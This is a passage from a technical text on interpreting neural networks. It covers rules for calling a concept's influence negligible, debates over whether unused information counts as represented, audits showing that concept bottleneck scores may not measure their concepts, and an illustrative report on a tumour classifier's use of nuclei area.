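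Separate estimates with intervals take more space, but they let the analyst distinguish a negligible effect from a poorly measured one. Askari and Golnari needed this distinction to argue that demographic encoding doesn't predict which patients' data leak. They required the whole 95% interval of each correlation to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, because a non-significant p-value wouldn't have shown that the correlation was negligible. They also required encoding to explain less than 1% of additional variance, even at the upper end of its interval. All 72 associations in one dataset met both conditions. An analyst could test influence in a similar way, by choosing the smallest effect that would matter and calling the influence negligible only if the whole interval is smaller than that.

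Stating the rule for each verdict also helps. In the test of shortcuts and overlaps, Sharma counts a loss as inconclusive if it appears in 11 to 17 of the 20 random pairings. Sharma also notes that the pairings reuse patients, so this count measures stability, not statistical significance. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) goes further by fixing its decision procedure before collecting the data that would settle the question. It also accompanies every null result with the smallest effect its method can detect. But it tests influence by editing activations along the reading direction, so some of its null results could come from using the wrong direction.

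### Does unused information count as represented?

Researchers often say that a network "represents" a concept, and they disagree about whether this requires the network to use the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word into three levels:

- At level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Your heart rate represents your excitement.
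- At level 2, the information must be relevant to a goal, in a format that later processing could use, or both.
- At level 3, the system must actually use the state.

The stain number in the two-number network counts as a representation of stain at level 1, and also at level 2 if that level requires only a usable format. It does not count at level 3, because the head does not use it.

The permissive view has a long history in philosophy. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a tradition that starts from cases such as smoke carrying information about fire. If representing the world only means carrying information about it, probes are directly relevant, and nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. Requiring that a representation be used also excludes some states that matter for learning. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone memorises a foreign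 phrase by its sound, and the memory has little effect on their behaviour until they learn what the phrase means.

The permissive view has trouble explaining mistakes, though. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of an object, and it seems natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, even though it carries as much information about the location as before. It can also be unclear what a state represents. *Representation in large language models* discusses probes for truth that failed on negated sentences, probably because they had learned another property that correlated with truth in the training data.

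Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should distinguish represented information from information that is "computationally implicated", meaning that later computations use it. They count unused information as represented, but ask researchers to remove or change information and check the downstream effects before claiming that it matters. Even then, an effect doesn't reveal what a component does, because it also depends on how the rest of the system responds. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, whereas permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers switch off some of their components.

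Baker and colleagues don't choose between the levels, because each level serves a different purpose. This seems right for concept explanations. A developer who releases a foundation model should care about usable information, since anyone could train a head that relies on stain. A hospital that runs one fixed head needs to know what that head uses. The measurements don't depend on how "represents" is defined, so an analyst can avoid the word and write "a linear probe predicts stain" or "the output changes by 2 points".

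### Routing the decision through concepts

Another option is to build a network whose output can depend only on named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each concept and then predicts the answer from those scores. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, add a similar stage to an existing network. They freeze its earlier layers, convert the activation into one vector per concept, and train a new head that receives only these vectors. Training encourages three properties:

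- Necessity: switching on an absent concept shouldn't change the output.
- Sufficiency: the separate effects of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
- Independence: the separate effects of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

They then measured how much of the concepts' total effect on the output came from concepts that were present. In a simulation in which one aircraft follows another, the share was 94.5% for the new design and 50.0% for an earlier wrapper called CW-Net. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so an even spread would produce 50%. Yet CW-Net identified its two pairs of concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy. On CUB, a photo collection covering 200 bird species, the share was 91.3% for the new design and 41.6% for an ordinary bottleneck model, which had a concept accuracy of 97.7%. Accurate concept scores don't guarantee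 that the right concepts drive the output, even in a model built around concepts.

The necessity rule is debatable. It would penalise a tumour classifier for responding when someone adds a sign of cancer to a patch that lacks it, even though a pathologist would want that response.

A wrapper also doesn't explain the original network. Rountree and colleagues say that they measure effects within the wrapper. For example, the three hospital patches have (size, stain) activations of (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3). The original head computes 2 × size, which gives scores of 4, 6 and 8. A wrapper whose only concept is stain could get the same scores by computing 2 × stain + 2. Its output would depend entirely on stain, which the original head ignores. If a hospital uses the wrapper in place of the original, it needs an explanation of the wrapper, but it should also check that the wrapper performs as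 well as the original. In a driving game, the new wrapper had a mean squared error of 0.0419 in its actions, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both completed the task.

Even when the decision must pass through concept scores, the scores may not measure the concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, gave classifiers the human annotations of the concepts in each bird photograph. The best classifier identified species with 37.5% accuracy. An ordinary bottleneck model reached 72.6%, and a concept embedding model (CEM), which also passes on a longer vector for each concept, reached 76.9%. The annotations come from one person per image and contain errors, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit on the accuracy possible from the concepts alone, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

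Some of CEM's extra information did not pass through the scores, since a classifier fitted to the scores alone reached only 69.7%. Much of the rest was in the scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained models in which each concept score could depend on only a small patch of the image, then predicted the species from the scores.

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
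|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores carry about as much information about species as the human annotations do. This suggests that the unrestricted model's scores also reflect other signs of the species, though changing the network may have had other effects. Training the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

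The labels make this problem more likely. The usual version of CUB gives every image of a species the same concept labels, which match the annotations of individual images only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore score well on "striped wing" by recognising the species from its head. In the 33-pixel model, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often came from the head. Blurring the body part that a concept describes lowered CEM's score for the concept by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. If a person looked at the wing and corrected such a score, they would be changing something other than the model's evidence about the wing.

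A bottleneck can guarantee that the output depends on the concept scores, but someone still has to check what the scores measure. Blurring or editing the relevant part of the image is a better check than concept accuracy.

### An example report for nuclei area

The table below reports on one concept in a tumour classifier, using values invented for illustration. It includes a baseline without activations because some of what a probe predicts may be predictable without them. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure only what activations add to such a baseline. Using word identity as the baseline, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought.

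The analyst decides before the test that an effect smaller than 2 percentage points in either direction is negligible. If the 95% interval lies entirely above 2 or entirely below −2, the verdict is "used". If it lies entirely between −2 and 2, the influence is negligible. Any other result is inconclusive. For an encoded concept, an interval from −0.9 to 1.3 would give "encoded, with negligible influence", while one from −1 to 5 would be inconclusive about influence.

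| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this classifier's tumour probability depend on the average area of the nuclei? |
| Network and layer | The classifier in clinical use, with its original head; block 4 of 5 |
| Data | 1,200 patches from 120 patients at four hospitals; 80 patients for fitting, 40 for testing |
| Concept measure | Average area from hand-drawn outlines; standard deviation 10 µm² |
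| Probe | Ridge regression on average-pooled activations; a probe with one hidden layer as a check |
| Baselines (test R²) | Shuffled areas: −0.02. Untrained copy of the network: 0.21. Stain and crowding without activations: 0.18 |
| Encoding (test R²) | Ridge: 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66). Hidden layer: 0.61 (0.52 to 0.69). Activations plus stain and crowding: 0.62, or 0.44 above the baseline without activations |
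| Intervention | A shift equal to 10 µm² along the writing direction, estimated by regressing activations on area, stain and crowding |
| Check on the direction | In 50 patches with digitally enlarged nuclei, the activations moved in a similar direction (average cosine similarity 0.81) |
| Effect size | Tumour probability rises by 6.1 percentage points on average, and rises in 84% of test patches |
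| Uncertainty | 95% interval 4.0 to 8.3 points, from 1,000 resamples of patients, with the direction refitted each time |
| Control | For 200 directions fitted to shuffled areas, 95% of effects lie between −1.1 and 1.2 points |
| Effect of editing the images | 5.2 points (2.1 to 8.4) for enlarging the nuclei by 10 µm² |
| Verdict | Encoded and used. Larger nuclei raise this classifier's tumour probability for most patches. The verdict covers this head, this layer and patients like those tested, and it lapses if anyone retrains the head |
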